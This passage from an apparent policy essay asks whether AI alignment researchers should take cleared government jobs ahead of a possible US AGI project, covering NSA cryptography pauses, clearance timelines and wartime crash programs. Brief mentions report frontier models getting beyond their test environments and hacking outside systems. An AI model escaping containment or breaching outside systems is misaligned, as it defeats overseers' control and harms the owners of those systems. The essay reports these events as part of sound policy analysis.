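The memorandum also directs agencies to make sure that nobody, including its developer, can disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the military depends on without prior approval. This makes sense as a way to stop a company from switching off a weapon during a war, but a lab that discovered a dangerous flaw in such a model might also need permission to fix it. An official would then have to decide how urgent the request was, and would need to understand alignment to do so, whether or not the government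 ever builds AGI.

### Clearances inside the companies

The pauses in cryptography research are the strongest sign of state control so far. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies hadn't broken modern encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

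Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three companies had paused the research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been on hold since October, according to one of them, and Google's cryptography research had come to a virtual standstill in November. The Reuters story of December 6, which ran as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), also described what might come next. The NSA is considering three rules:

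- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get the first look at any significant code-breaking results.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

These proposals are undecided. The NSA has shown them to the companies, but Reuters couldn't find out whether they would become formal requirements, which agency would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. The pauses are also disputed. VandeHei wasn't sure that every company had complied, and on December 8 the NSA pushed back on reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

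Most of the story rests on anonymous sources, although several news organizations reported parts of it separately. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) traces it from The Information to The New York Times, Axios and Reuters. The best on-the-record evidence comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said on a podcast that the government was right to decide for itself who sees such work, and when. His remark doesn't confirm a pause at any particular company, but it strongly suggests that the government hasn't left the matter to the labs.

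The NSA's clearance proposal would bring the secrecy of a government project into private companies even if no such project existed. A researcher could still work for Google but need the government's permission to read a colleague's results. The argument for placing experts early assumes people get clearances by going to work for national security agencies, but under this proposal some people at the labs would need them too.

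This would make an existing clearance more valuable, at least for a while. If the rule took effect suddenly, most researchers would have to wait for a clearance, while those who already held one from an earlier job could keep working. The rule could also divide a lab's safety team. If a model was very good at breaking codes and the government classified the test results, a safety researcher without a clearance might be unable to read an important part of the evidence about their own company's model. A former NSA employee at the lab or an alignment specialist at the NSA might be able to read it.

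Foreign researchers would have the most to lose. One of the Reuters sources said that the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to look at it. Companies would have to seek exemptions or restrict key research to American staff. A senior researcher told the Harris brothers that well over half of frontier lab researchers were born abroad. If that is right, a broad clearance rule would be very disruptive. A narrow one might affect only a few dozen people.

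Such restrictions may also never spread beyond cryptography. Altman called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government's interest in it is so strong. The NSA has always broken codes, but no agency has a comparable claim to the research behind ordinary language models. Private employees doing sensitive government work commonly need clearances, but officials have rarely used clearance requirements to restrict theoretical science. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs, and eventually failed.

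Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, expects the new effort to fail too, because foreign companies would be free to do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for this kind of mathematics, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead it was supposed to protect. That would be a good reason to drop the rules, but an official who fears losing the race could also see it as a reason to restart the research in secret, under government direction.

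The public heard about the pauses only around the end of November, months after the companies and the government began talking, so an outsider would have had no warning. That should worry anyone who plans to wait for public signs of a project before applying for a job.

### The public case for and against a takeover

By late 2026, the case for public control rested on the dangers of the technology itself as well as the fear of Chinese spies. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". On the day Trump signed the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. It is odd to let people who answer to shareholders make the decisions about a product that might endanger everyone. The accord calls for the same companies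 to check themselves, with help from auditors they choose.

But a takeover would transfer those decisions to people with their own reasons to hurry. Officials complained that 90 days of testing was too long, and the Pentagon punished a company for keeping limits on how the military could use its model. Putting the most capable AI under the president's command would also remove a check that private companies now provide, at least by refusing some requests. People who trust the government more than the labs tend to think of nuclear weapons officers and inspectors, while those who trust it less tend to think of surveillance.

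Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, takes a moderate position in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, arguing that self-regulation can work only if industry collaborates with government and others. This is close to what the administration has been doing, and it requires officials who can tell whether a company's claims about its own model are true.

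### Britain and China

Britain has less to nationalize than the United States because its best-known lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. The British government therefore relies mainly on testing. Its AI Security Institute, a civilian body, evaluates the leading models, and Axios reports that British intelligence agencies say they have access to Mythos through the institute. An alignment specialist in London can therefore examine frontier models, and influence what the intelligence agencies learn about them, without joining one of those agencies. In the United States, an intelligence agency has the power to decide which models need extra attention.

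China has stronger control over its companies. Developers must pass a security assessment and register their systems before offering many AI services to the public, and DeepSeek's reported passport rule suggests that research staff face restrictions too. Yet Luong found that Chinese policy is aimed mostly at goals such as manufacturing productivity. A state can tightly control its AI companies without directing them to build AGI, and the United States could end up doing the same.

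### How the forecast for 2027 or 2028 stands

Aschenbrenner was right that frightening events would come by about 2026, and he expected them to push the government toward a project. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed tests in which models got beyond their test environments, and the encryption findings followed. After the escapes, Trump asked the companies to police themselves, which counts against both Aschenbrenner's dates and his explanation of how a project would start. But in response to the encryption findings, officials reportedly acted within months, in secret, and got at least some of what they asked for.

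Officials seem to respond more forcefully to a threat to state secrets than to a model that escapes its test environment. If so, a theft, a Chinese breakthrough or a new code-breaking result is most likely to set off a project, and its leaders will think about security first. Alignment specialists would then join a project that others had designed to solve a different problem.

The forecast still has up to two years left to come true. That could happen quickly, because policy depends so much on one president, who rejected a finished order on the day he was due to sign it. But by December 2026 there was no public sign that officials were preparing to merge the labs or take over their main training work, and the administration's purchasing policy was evidence against such plans.

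As a rough judgment, there is about a 15% chance that by the end of 2028 the government will be setting the aims and pace of the leading labs' main training runs, whoever owns the labs. The chance that it will own a leading lab outright is 1% or 2%. There is a much higher chance, perhaps 60%, that some researchers at a frontier lab will be required to hold clearances for part of their work. This is more likely because the NSA is already considering such a requirement and OpenAI's chief executive has accepted that these decisions belong to the government. The 15% estimate would be higher for someone who expects AGI by 2028, because the government would then have much more reason to intervene.

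These estimates should rise if the Super Intelligence Force proposes compulsory testing when its 120 days end in February, if Congress funds a training program on the scale of a frontier lab's, or if the NSA extends its clearance proposal from cryptography to the methods labs use to train their models. The NSA change would matter most to the case for placing safety experts in agencies, because it would make secret the work that alignment researchers most need to see.

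## How long does a security clearance take, and who cannot get one?

A sponsor has to request a clearance for a particular job, so an alignment researcher can't get one first and look for classified work afterwards. This rules out the easiest way to prepare for a government AGI project, which would be for a few hundred safety researchers to get clearances now and continue their ordinary work until they were needed.

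Under the federal regulations for contractors (published online in the eCFR), a company may request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, and only when a classified contract makes access essential. It may not use requests to build a "cache of cleared employees". It can start the process before someone's first day, but only once the candidate has accepted a written offer, and the job must begin within 45 days of the clearance being granted. The company also needs its own clearance, which it can't apply for without a sponsor. A safety nonprofit with no classified work therefore can't get its staff cleared in advance.

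Agencies and contractors can also sponsor consultants, so a researcher who occasionally advised an agency could in principle hold a clearance and keep a job elsewhere.

### From job offer to classified work

At the intelligence agencies, the process starts with a conditional job offer, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*. The candidate then fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which asks where they have lived and worked for the past ten years, and about foreign contacts, foreign travel and illegal drug use over the past seven years. In spring 2026, investigators sent back about 3% of cases for problems such as missing fingerprints, and each took an average of 12.5 days to sort out, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government.

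Investigators check the candidate's credit, jobs, education and addresses. They also interview friends, neighbors, co-workers and usually the candidate. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, though several intelligence agencies investigate their own recruits. Some agencies also require a psychological or medical exam, or a polygraph test with questions about crime, drugs, espionage and lies on the SF-86.

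An official called an adjudicator then decides whether to trust the candidate with secrets. All agencies use the same 13 guidelines, which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent Directive 4, *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). They cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, money, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers. Under the guidelines, adjudicators consider the whole person instead of using a points system, including how long ago something happened and how likely it is to happen again. A single serious problem can be enough to refuse a clearance, and adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

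A favorable decision makes someone eligible to see secrets but doesn't entitle them to any. They must also sign a nondisclosure agreement, have a job that requires the information, and be admitted to any compartment that holds it. Admission to a compartment can be slow for reasons that have nothing to do with the candidate. The minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where officials and contractors discuss industrial security, record contractors' complaints that the military services had left the problem unresolved for more than a year. An Air Force pilot program cut the time by 60% to 80% and recovered about $100 million a year in lost working time, so most of that delay was evidently paperwork.

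The Energy Department has its own clearances, called Q and L, because a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, protects nuclear secrets. The department's rule in the eCFR covers access to classified matter and to special nuclear material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium. A Q clearance requires the same level of investigation as Top Secret, and an L the same as Secret. The department has dropped its own criteria in favor of the 13 guidelines, so on paper a Q is as hard to get as a Top Secret clearance. A researcher with a Q would still need separate admission to an NSA compartment, and an NSA employee with a Top Secret clearance would need separate approval to see a weapon design. An AGI project at a nuclear weapons laboratory might need people with both kinds of access.

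### How long it takes

The newest DCSA figures for contractors, which ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported in September 2026, are averages in days:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

A Top Secret clearance takes about eight months. For both Secret and Top Secret clearances, adjudication takes longer than the investigation. The intelligence agencies quote an average of nine to twelve months for their whole hiring process after the conditional offer.

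The government-wide average looks much better, but it leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, which could easily include an alignment researcher with collaborators in four countries. The Performance Accountability Council projected an average of 146 days for Top Secret and other high-risk cases in spring 2026, down from 220 in the summer of 2025, although its target is 75. The average also includes very many military recruits, so ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) warns that it differs significantly from contractors' experience.

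Investigations have become faster. The fastest 90% at the Top Secret level took an average of 157 days in the summer of 2025 and 67 days the following spring. It is harder to tell whether contractors have gained much, because the totals cover different groups. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave a total of 227 days for Top Secret at the end of 2025, but that figure also covered only the fastest 90%, while the newer figure of 243 days covers everyone. Some of the waiting has also moved from investigation to adjudication. As DCSA worked through its old investigations, it sent many finished cases to the adjudicators, who in March had a backlog of about 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases.

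The number of unfinished investigations fell from 259,000 in the summer of 2024 to about 98,000 in January 2026. It then began to rise again as the armed forces and other agencies submitted more requests and automated monitoring of people who already had clearances produced more alerts for investigators to follow up. The Performance Accountability Council's progress report puts the spring total at 121,000, but its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts it at more than 152,000.

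Clearance statistics often disagree like this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked a sample from 2024 and found that 86% of the timeliness figures were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025). Much of the data that officials gave Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was. Agencies say they have since corrected the method, so the 2026 figures should be better, but a difference of a few weeks between two reports may mean nothing.

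The wait also leaves agencies short of people they have already chosen. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes this problem at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which was rebuilding its workforce after cuts the year before.

In June a DCSA official claimed that AI was cutting background checks from months to hours. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency wanted AI to make many small decisions and then bring the result to a human. Contractor figures three months later still showed 97 days for a Top Secret investigation and another 126 for adjudication. The claim and the figures could both be right if AI speeds up individual record checks but cases then wait for a person. Agencies can also use an automated system called eVetting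 to adjudicate simple cases, and 39 of a planned 68 had adopted it by the summer. eVetting will probably help a young recruit with no foreign ties more than a machine learning researcher with a Canadian passport and a spouse from China.

### Interim clearances and other shortcuts

The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people being vetted can start work before the final decision, once the agency has made a preliminary one based on their forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks. The preliminary decision took about 24 days for high-risk jobs in spring 2026. The Council's estimate is based on reports from roughly half the agencies and includes many jobs with no classified work, so it is little help in predicting how soon an alignment researcher could read secret test results.

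To do that early, the researcher would need an interim clearance, which officials now call temporary eligibility. The government can grant one at any level for up to a year if the first checks find nothing adverse. Noncitizens can't get one, and officials can withdraw it without allowing an appeal. Compartment managers decide whether to accept it. Someone with only a temporary Top Secret clearance can't see Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets such as weapon designs.

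An agency that badly wanted a particular researcher would have some discretion. The 13 guidelines allow it to clear someone who falls short of the usual standards if it records an exception. Senior officials can also move a case to the front of the queue, and during the Second World War they overrode security objections to some of the scientists they needed. Someone powerful has to know of the researcher and request these shortcuts, so safety experts have a reason to get to know officials early, whether or not they work for those officials.

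### Keeping a clearance and taking it elsewhere

Someone with a current clearance can sometimes change jobs quickly. Transfers within the Defense Department take about two days. The contractor rule requires officials to accept an earlier decision if the investigation was thorough enough for the new post and nothing bad has come to light since.

Moving to an intelligence agency can be much slower. The agencies warn applicants that an existing clearance may not speed up the process, although they may reuse another agency's investigation from the past seven years. The GAO reported in 2024 that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence lacked reliable data on how often agencies honor each other's clearance decisions.

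People lose access to secrets when they leave the job that required it, but their eligibility can last longer. Under the vetting system the government is phasing in, someone who has been away for more than five years must repeat initial vetting. After a shorter absence, the check should be lighter, but the new employer must still confirm that the person remains eligible and that the old investigation is recent enough.

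A researcher could come closest to getting a speculative clearance by spending two years in a cleared job and then returning to a safety organization. They would remain relatively quick to clear for several years afterwards. If the clearance is the main benefit of an early job, they could keep most of that benefit without spending a whole career in an agency. But they would have some lasting obligations. The nondisclosure agreement doesn't end with the job, and former officials often have to submit writing about their work for government review before publishing it.

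### Who can't get one

The government turns down very few of the people it vets. The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals told NISPPAC that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. A first-time applicant's odds are probably somewhat worse, since this figure includes people who already had clearances, and employers have little reason to sponsor anyone who seems likely to fail. Still, for an American citizen who is honest on the form, delay is usually a bigger risk than refusal.

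Noncitizens can't get an ordinary clearance, even if they are permanent residents. The only exception for contractors is a Limited Access Authorization, which the government grants in rare cases to foreigners with unusual skills when no suitable citizen is readily available. It doesn't cover Top Secret information, intelligence or Restricted Data, so the holder couldn't see most of what an AGI project would want to hide. Expanding the program, as the Harris brothers proposed, would help little unless those limits also changed. A permanent resident usually has to wait five years before applying for citizenship.

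It is hard to find out how many AI researchers this excludes. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cites a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which nearly half of top-tier AI researchers were originally from China. But MacroPolo based origin on where people took their undergraduate degrees, and it counted researchers worldwide, including those who had never worked in the United States. The estimate that the Harris brothers heard from a senior lab researcher counts everyone born abroad, even those who have since become citizens. Neither figure gives the share of AI researchers in the United States who are foreign nationals, and neither is specific to alignment. Still, they make it likely that a project would have to do without a large share of the best people.

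The loss would be smaller if the secret part of the project were small. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to protect AI models, told AI Frontiers that most work at the labs doesn't require direct access to the full model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If only the weights were secret, foreign researchers could do a lot of alignment work outside the secure area. But Nevo was talking about protection from theft, and officials might also classify test results or training methods. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) recommends vetting people at the labs according to the risk they pose, so that companies can keep hiring from abroad. The NSA's proposal to require clearances for some company cryptographers would make that hiring harder.

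Citizens with foreign ties can get clearances, but they have more to explain. Adjudicators consider which country is involved and whether a relative, friend or professional contact there could expose the applicant to pressure. They also consider housemates of any citizenship, which could matter to the many young AI researchers who live in shared houses in Berkeley. Strong ties to the United States count in the applicant's favor, as does having only casual, infrequent contact with people abroad. Applicants can hold dual citizenship and still get a clearance, but they may be disqualified for hiding it.

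Past drug use is often forgivable, particularly if it was infrequent or long ago and the applicant can show that it has stopped, but federal law forbids agencies from clearing people who currently use illegal drugs. Marijuana counts as illegal even in states that allow it, because the guidelines follow the federal list of controlled substances. For someone in San Francisco who might want a cleared job in two years, stopping any drug use now may be the most useful preparation.

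Lying about any of this is usually worse than having done it. Deliberate omissions from the SF-86 are a separate problem under the guidelines, and refusing to answer investigators' questions truthfully will normally end the application. An applicant who left something out can still recover by correcting the omission promptly, before anyone confronts them.

Under the guidelines, adjudicators can count an unauthorized release of a company's proprietary information against an applicant, as well as a broken written commitment to an employer. Both provisions matter particularly to people from frontier labs. A researcher who leaked evidence that a model was dangerous might have done the public a service, but would have to defend the leak to an official whose job is to select people who keep secrets. The labs' most outspoken safety critics may therefore have more trouble getting cleared than colleagues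 who stayed quiet. The guidelines don't list opposition to an AGI project as a concern, so arguing against one in public shouldn't count against an applicant, although political appointees face separate screening of their views.

### How the wait compares with the warning

Suppose an American alignment researcher with a clean record and no clearance starts applying on the day a government project becomes visible. Expedited hiring first takes three to six months. A Top Secret clearance then takes another eight months on average for a contractor, or nine to twelve at an intelligence agency. Admission to a compartment may take another one to three months, but this is an assumption because there seems to be no public average.

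That comes to 12 to 17 months at the contractor's pace and 13 to 21 months at an intelligence agency. An interim clearance might shorten the middle step to about a month, and a clearance that the new employer accepted immediately would shorten it to almost nothing.

| Starting position | Months until access | 6 months' warning | 18 months' warning | 36 months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clearance, intelligence agency | 13–21 | Too late | Uncertain | In time |
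| No clearance, contractor's pace | 12–17 | Too late | Barely in time | In time |
| Interim clearance | 5–10 | Uncertain | In time | In time |
| Existing clearance, accepted at once | 4–9 | Uncertain | In time | In time |

The totals could be a month or two too high, because a private contractor may hire faster than an agency and some of the steps can overlap. But they cover only the time until the researcher gets access. The researcher then has to learn how the organization works and earn some trust. If that took six months, a researcher at the contractor's pace would need 18 to 23 months to become useful, and would miss decisions made within 18 months of the first signs.

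With three years' warning, safety experts would have almost no need to join beforehand just to get cleared, unless they are foreign nationals who must first become citizens. With six months' warning, even an existing clearance might not be enough, because hiring and admission could take the full six months. Only someone already in the right office could count on being there in time. A clearance makes the most difference with about nine to 21 months' warning, when a cleared researcher would probably arrive in time but an uncleared one might not.

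A crash program could raise or lower these figures. Its leaders could put their own recruits ahead of everyone else's, or they could request thousands of clearances at once and lengthen the adjudicators' queue. They might also have to wait for a secure facility, which contractors told NISPPAC takes the government 12 to 18 months to accredit. New staff could get their clearances during that wait, but the officials designing the project could meet in secure rooms they already had.

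## How did wartime crash programs find their scientists?

Today, an alignment researcher without a clearance would need a year or more to join a secret AGI project. The crash programs of the Second World War put physicists and mathematicians to work within months, and in a few cases within days. Their speed counts against the premise that the government can't recruit and clear experts fast enough once a project has begun. But a few administrators had usually made the major decisions about how the programs were organized before most of the scientists arrived.

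| Program | Go-ahead | When specialists started | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | Outbreak of war, September 1939 | Within days to a few months | Universities, after prewar training |
| MIT Radiation Laboratory | Contract, October 1940 | Recruiting began at once | University physics departments |
| Los Alamos | Decision to form a new project, October 1942 | March and April 1943 | Earlier bomb research and other war work |
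| Operation Warp Speed | Announcement, May 2020 | Already at work | Drug companies |

### The bomb program's slow start

In October 1939, after a warning from Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, President Roosevelt set up a Committee on Uranium. Its chairman was Lyman Briggs, a physicist who ran the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). The committee made its first grant in February 1940, giving $6,000 for Enrico Fermi's research on chain reactions, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*.

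That June Roosevelt put the committee under the National Defense Research Committee, a new body led by Vannevar Bush that organized American science for war. Bush added five scientists to the committee and, in deference to the Army and Navy, excluded foreign-born scientists from membership, although they had been its core scientific support. Szilard, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, all Hungarian émigrés, had attended its first meeting. The policy had softened by the following summer, when Bush and his colleague James Conant put Fermi, an Italian, in charge of a subsection on theory.

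Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts three years of minor government commitment, costing about $15 million in total. The government spent more than 100 times as much in the three years after September 1942. A shortage of recruits doesn't explain the delay. British scientists sent the MAUD report on their latest bomb work, but Briggs filed it away without showing it to the American scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, eventually flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* recounts that Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on October 9, 1941.

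A safety specialist who had joined Briggs's committee in 1939 would have had very little safety work to do for about two years. After that, the important decisions came quickly. In December 1941 Bush put the program under his direct supervision. Its scientific committee, by then called the S-1 Section, learned of the new "all out" effort at a meeting on December 6. Smyth notes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that nobody had formally consulted the section about the reorganization, though most of its members strongly favored it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, broad policy was mainly the responsibility of Bush, the vice president, the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff.

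In June 1942 the Army took responsibility for the large-scale work, and by the next spring it was responsible for almost all of the program. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information, research scientists went from dominating the program to supporting an Army construction enterprise.

If someone had applied for a cleared job on the day of that December meeting and waited the 12 to 17 months that a contractor's recruit can expect today, they would have started between December 1942 and May 1943, just as the Army was completing its takeover. This timing is the best evidence in the wartime record for placing experts early. But even the scientists who were in place had no vote, so an expert who arrived early would also have needed Bush to listen.

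### Recruiting for Los Alamos

Oppenheimer had directed the research on bomb design since June 1942. On November 9, he sent Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the program, a list of 44 scientists for a new laboratory (Oppenheimer, 1942). Twenty-nine already worked on the bomb research he coordinated. He wanted the other 15 released from jobs elsewhere, including four at the MIT Radiation Laboratory. Next to many of the names, he noted whether he, Ernest Lawrence or Edwin McMillan knew the man personally and had no reason to doubt his loyalty. At least two were foreigners who expected to become citizens soon, and he rated one of them, Emilio Segrè, essential.

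Oppenheimer and a few colleagues reached New Mexico on March 15, 1943, about four months after he sent the list. According to *Manhattan District History*, the laboratory's official record (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), enough people had arrived by late April to hold a series of conferences and plan the research. The laboratory's planners had expected a scientific staff of about 100, but the working population doubled roughly every nine months.

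The laboratory could fill its senior posts quickly because the country had already mobilized its scientists. Many had left their universities for war research, and Conant, who also led the National Defense Research Committee, could ask for their release. Three of the men Oppenheimer requested from other war work were citizens who had already passed a basic security check. Senior physicists usually knew someone at Los Alamos and were often eager to come.

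Junior scientists and technicians were harder to find. Security rules prevented the laboratory from sending recruiters to universities, so in late 1943 it brought in two outsiders to help, one of whom visited campuses on its behalf. It also took soldiers with technical training, including some of its own young employees whom the Army had drafted. An AGI project would probably have the same trouble, because its leaders would know the ten most famous alignment researchers but might struggle to find the next 200.

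### How Groves handled security

Hawkins and colleagues describe formal clearance at Los Alamos as "slow and cumbersome", especially in the first months. In September 1943 the laboratory got approval for a shortcut in which staff members vouched for one another's loyalty. David Hawkins, a philosopher who later wrote the first volume of the laboratory's history, administered its personnel security. He had belonged to the Communist Party until 1940, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

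The director, Oppenheimer, also had trouble getting a security clearance. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Groves recalled his security officers reporting that they "could not and would not clear him". On July 20, 1943, when Oppenheimer had been in charge of the bomb research for 13 months, Groves ordered them to clear him anyway, "irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer". In his own account of the order, reproduced in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind*, Groves explained that he thought Oppenheimer's value outweighed any risk.

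So a determined leader could get almost anyone in, but the people admitted this way depended on that leader. When Groves handed the program over to civilians after the war, he wrote to their chairman, David Lilienthal, to warn him that some of the employees had derogatory information in their files. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who discusses the letter on his blog Restricted Data, finds it odd because Groves had hired these people himself. Oppenheimer lost his own clearance in 1954. An alignment expert who got into an AGI project by a similar exception would be easy to remove, and so would be in a weak position to tell a general to stop a training run.

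The Manhattan Project also suffered a security failure when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, gave the Soviet Union detailed knowledge of the implosion bomb. Officials who know that history may be less willing than Groves to waive security rules, particularly for a project meant mainly to stay ahead of a foreign rival.

### Radar and codebreaking

The MIT Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar, began more than a year before the United States entered the war. The government approved its contract on October 25, 1940, and recruiting started immediately, according to Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*. Lawrence declined to direct the laboratory but used his contacts to recruit other physicists. It grew from 30 physicists in 1940 to almost 3,900 people by late 1945, according to the American Institute of Physics.

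Many of the first recruits were nuclear physicists, who knew about high-frequency equipment from building particle accelerators. This suggests that an AGI project could meet part of its need for alignment specialists by retraining people from neighboring fields. But here too the structure came first, since a committee under Alfred Loomis had decided to have a central laboratory and chosen its three problems before the laboratory had a director. Most of the staff returned to universities when the wartime laboratory closed at the end of 1945, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, so they had served for a few years without giving up their careers.

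Britain's codebreaking agency trained academics without employing them. The agency, which moved to Bletchley Park during the war, started with 55 staff and grew only gradually until the late 1930s. Bletchley Park counts the university recruiting of 1938 and 1939 among the greatest contributions of the agency's head, Alastair Denniston. He dined at several Oxford and Cambridge colleges, and academics promised him they would attend a training course. His colleague Josh Cooper, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Alastair Denniston*, thought the course's importance would be hard to exaggerate. A veteran codebreaker also searched both universities' staff and student lists for likely recruits, according to Churchill College's *Cambridge Alumni for Codebreakers event 2022* (2022).

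The recruiters asked Dennis Babbage, a fellow of Magdalene College, Cambridge, to do secret work if war came, and he attended a training session in London before it began. He reached Bletchley in January 1940. Alan Turing, who had also trained with the agency before the war, reported for duty the day after Britain declared war.

Jot101's *Wartime codebreaking*, which summarizes an article by the historian Ralph Erskine, describes an agency so short of money in the 1930s that it had hardly any codebreakers who could take on the German ciphers. Denniston then had to assemble an emergency team in the last days of peace, looking for "men of the Professor type". The list and the course still gave him people to call, and they cost very little.

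Denniston's scheme is the closest historical match for the reserve corps of AI experts that the Institute for Law & AI proposed. American limits on granting security clearances in advance would make it harder to copy, but an agency could still run an unclassified course for alignment researchers and keep a list of those who attended.

Somebody has to keep the list of potential recruits, however. Denniston had led the agency since its early years, so he knew what the work involved and had the standing to recruit for it. An alignment specialist inside the NSA or the Energy Department could keep a similar list and recruit for an AGI project. That is a good reason to place people early, though one or two might be enough.

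### Warp Speed's outside regulator

Operation Warp Speed, the American program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, had much less recruiting to do. Its chief scientific adviser was Moncef Slaoui, who had led vaccine research at GlaxoSmithKline, and an Army general ran its logistics. The scientists who developed the vaccines stayed at their companies. The first vaccine received emergency authorization in December 2020, seven months after the program was announced.

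The safety experts were already in government, at the Food and Drug Administration. In October 2020 the agency published guidance asking manufacturers for about two months of follow-up data on typical trial participants before it would authorize a Covid-19 vaccine. The White House had resisted the guidance because it made authorization before the November election very unlikely. Career officials in place before the emergency did hold a crash program to a safety standard, but they had the legal power to withhold authorization and worked outside the program they were checking. No federal law gives an agency the same power over AI models, and an alignment researcher at the NSA would not be outside the AGI project.

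### What happened to the bomb program's safety staff

The physicists who had to work with radiation were the first people in the bomb program to worry about it. They knew that many early researchers on radioactive materials had died young. In spring 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, set up a Health Division under the radiologist Robert Stone. Its two equally important aims were to protect the workers and the public, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Effects of Radiation* (2014).

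Stone therefore arrived before Groves, but this gave him little advantage because his division was small, far from the centers of power, and dependent on the Army for money and permission to do research. Groves thought the scientists' efforts to define radiation hazards could slow the weapon's development. In spring 1943 he created a separate medical section under his own control, which superseded Stone's authority. He chose Stafford Warren to run it. Warren had worked extensively for the Eastman Company and was used to the demands of industrial production. He also had the scientific training for the job, so the change didn't necessarily make the plants more dangerous. But decisions about safety now belonged to someone who reported to Groves, who was also responsible for the schedule.

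Louis Hempelmann, the doctor who ran the Health Group at Los Alamos, started about a year after Stone. He reported directly to Oppenheimer, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. He was badly unprepared, and later said he hadn't even known that occupational medicine existed. "We operated in the most primitive way, really," he recalled in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Manhattan Project Doctor Was Pioneer In Radiobiology Field*. To learn how to protect workers, he visited a Boston factory that made radium dials and copied some of its practices, as he explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Louis Hempelmann's Interview*.

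Donald Mastick, a chemist at Los Alamos, accidentally swallowed about ten micrograms of plutonium on August 1, 1944, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine During the Manhattan Project*. By August 16 Hempelmann had written to Oppenheimer about the health hazards of plutonium. ACHRE, a presidential committee that in the 1990s investigated radiation experiments on people, cites that memo and a letter from Oppenheimer to Hempelmann. So Hempelmann had the director's attention, which Stone never had from Groves. But in the later research on plutonium's effects, doctors working for the project injected plutonium into hospital patients, most of whom didn't know what they were getting. A safety team with good access to its leaders can end up serving the project's needs at other people's expense.

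The government expected some harm and deposited $1 million with the University of California, which ran Los Alamos under contract, to compensate employees for specified hazards. It did this after officials realized that radiation injuries might take 10 or 15 years to appear. After the first bomb test, in July 1945, the laboratory's business office bought 88 cows that had apparently suffered radioactive burns.

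The physicists had much more bargaining power than the doctors. Many of those whom Los Alamos hoped to hire had worked on other military research and strongly opposed compartmentalization. The Army agreed to let scientists talk freely to one another inside the laboratory in return for an isolated site and strict limits on travel. Oppenheimer, a civilian, took charge of security policy, which guaranteed that officers would not control those conversations. The Army could build a bomb without Stone but not without the physicists, so they won these terms even as newcomers.

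Alignment researchers might be in either position. If a project's models keep failing to follow instructions, its leaders will need researchers who can fix that, and those researchers could demand conditions for joining. If the models seem to work well and the alignment team keeps asking for delays, its position will look more like Stone's, even if its members joined early.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

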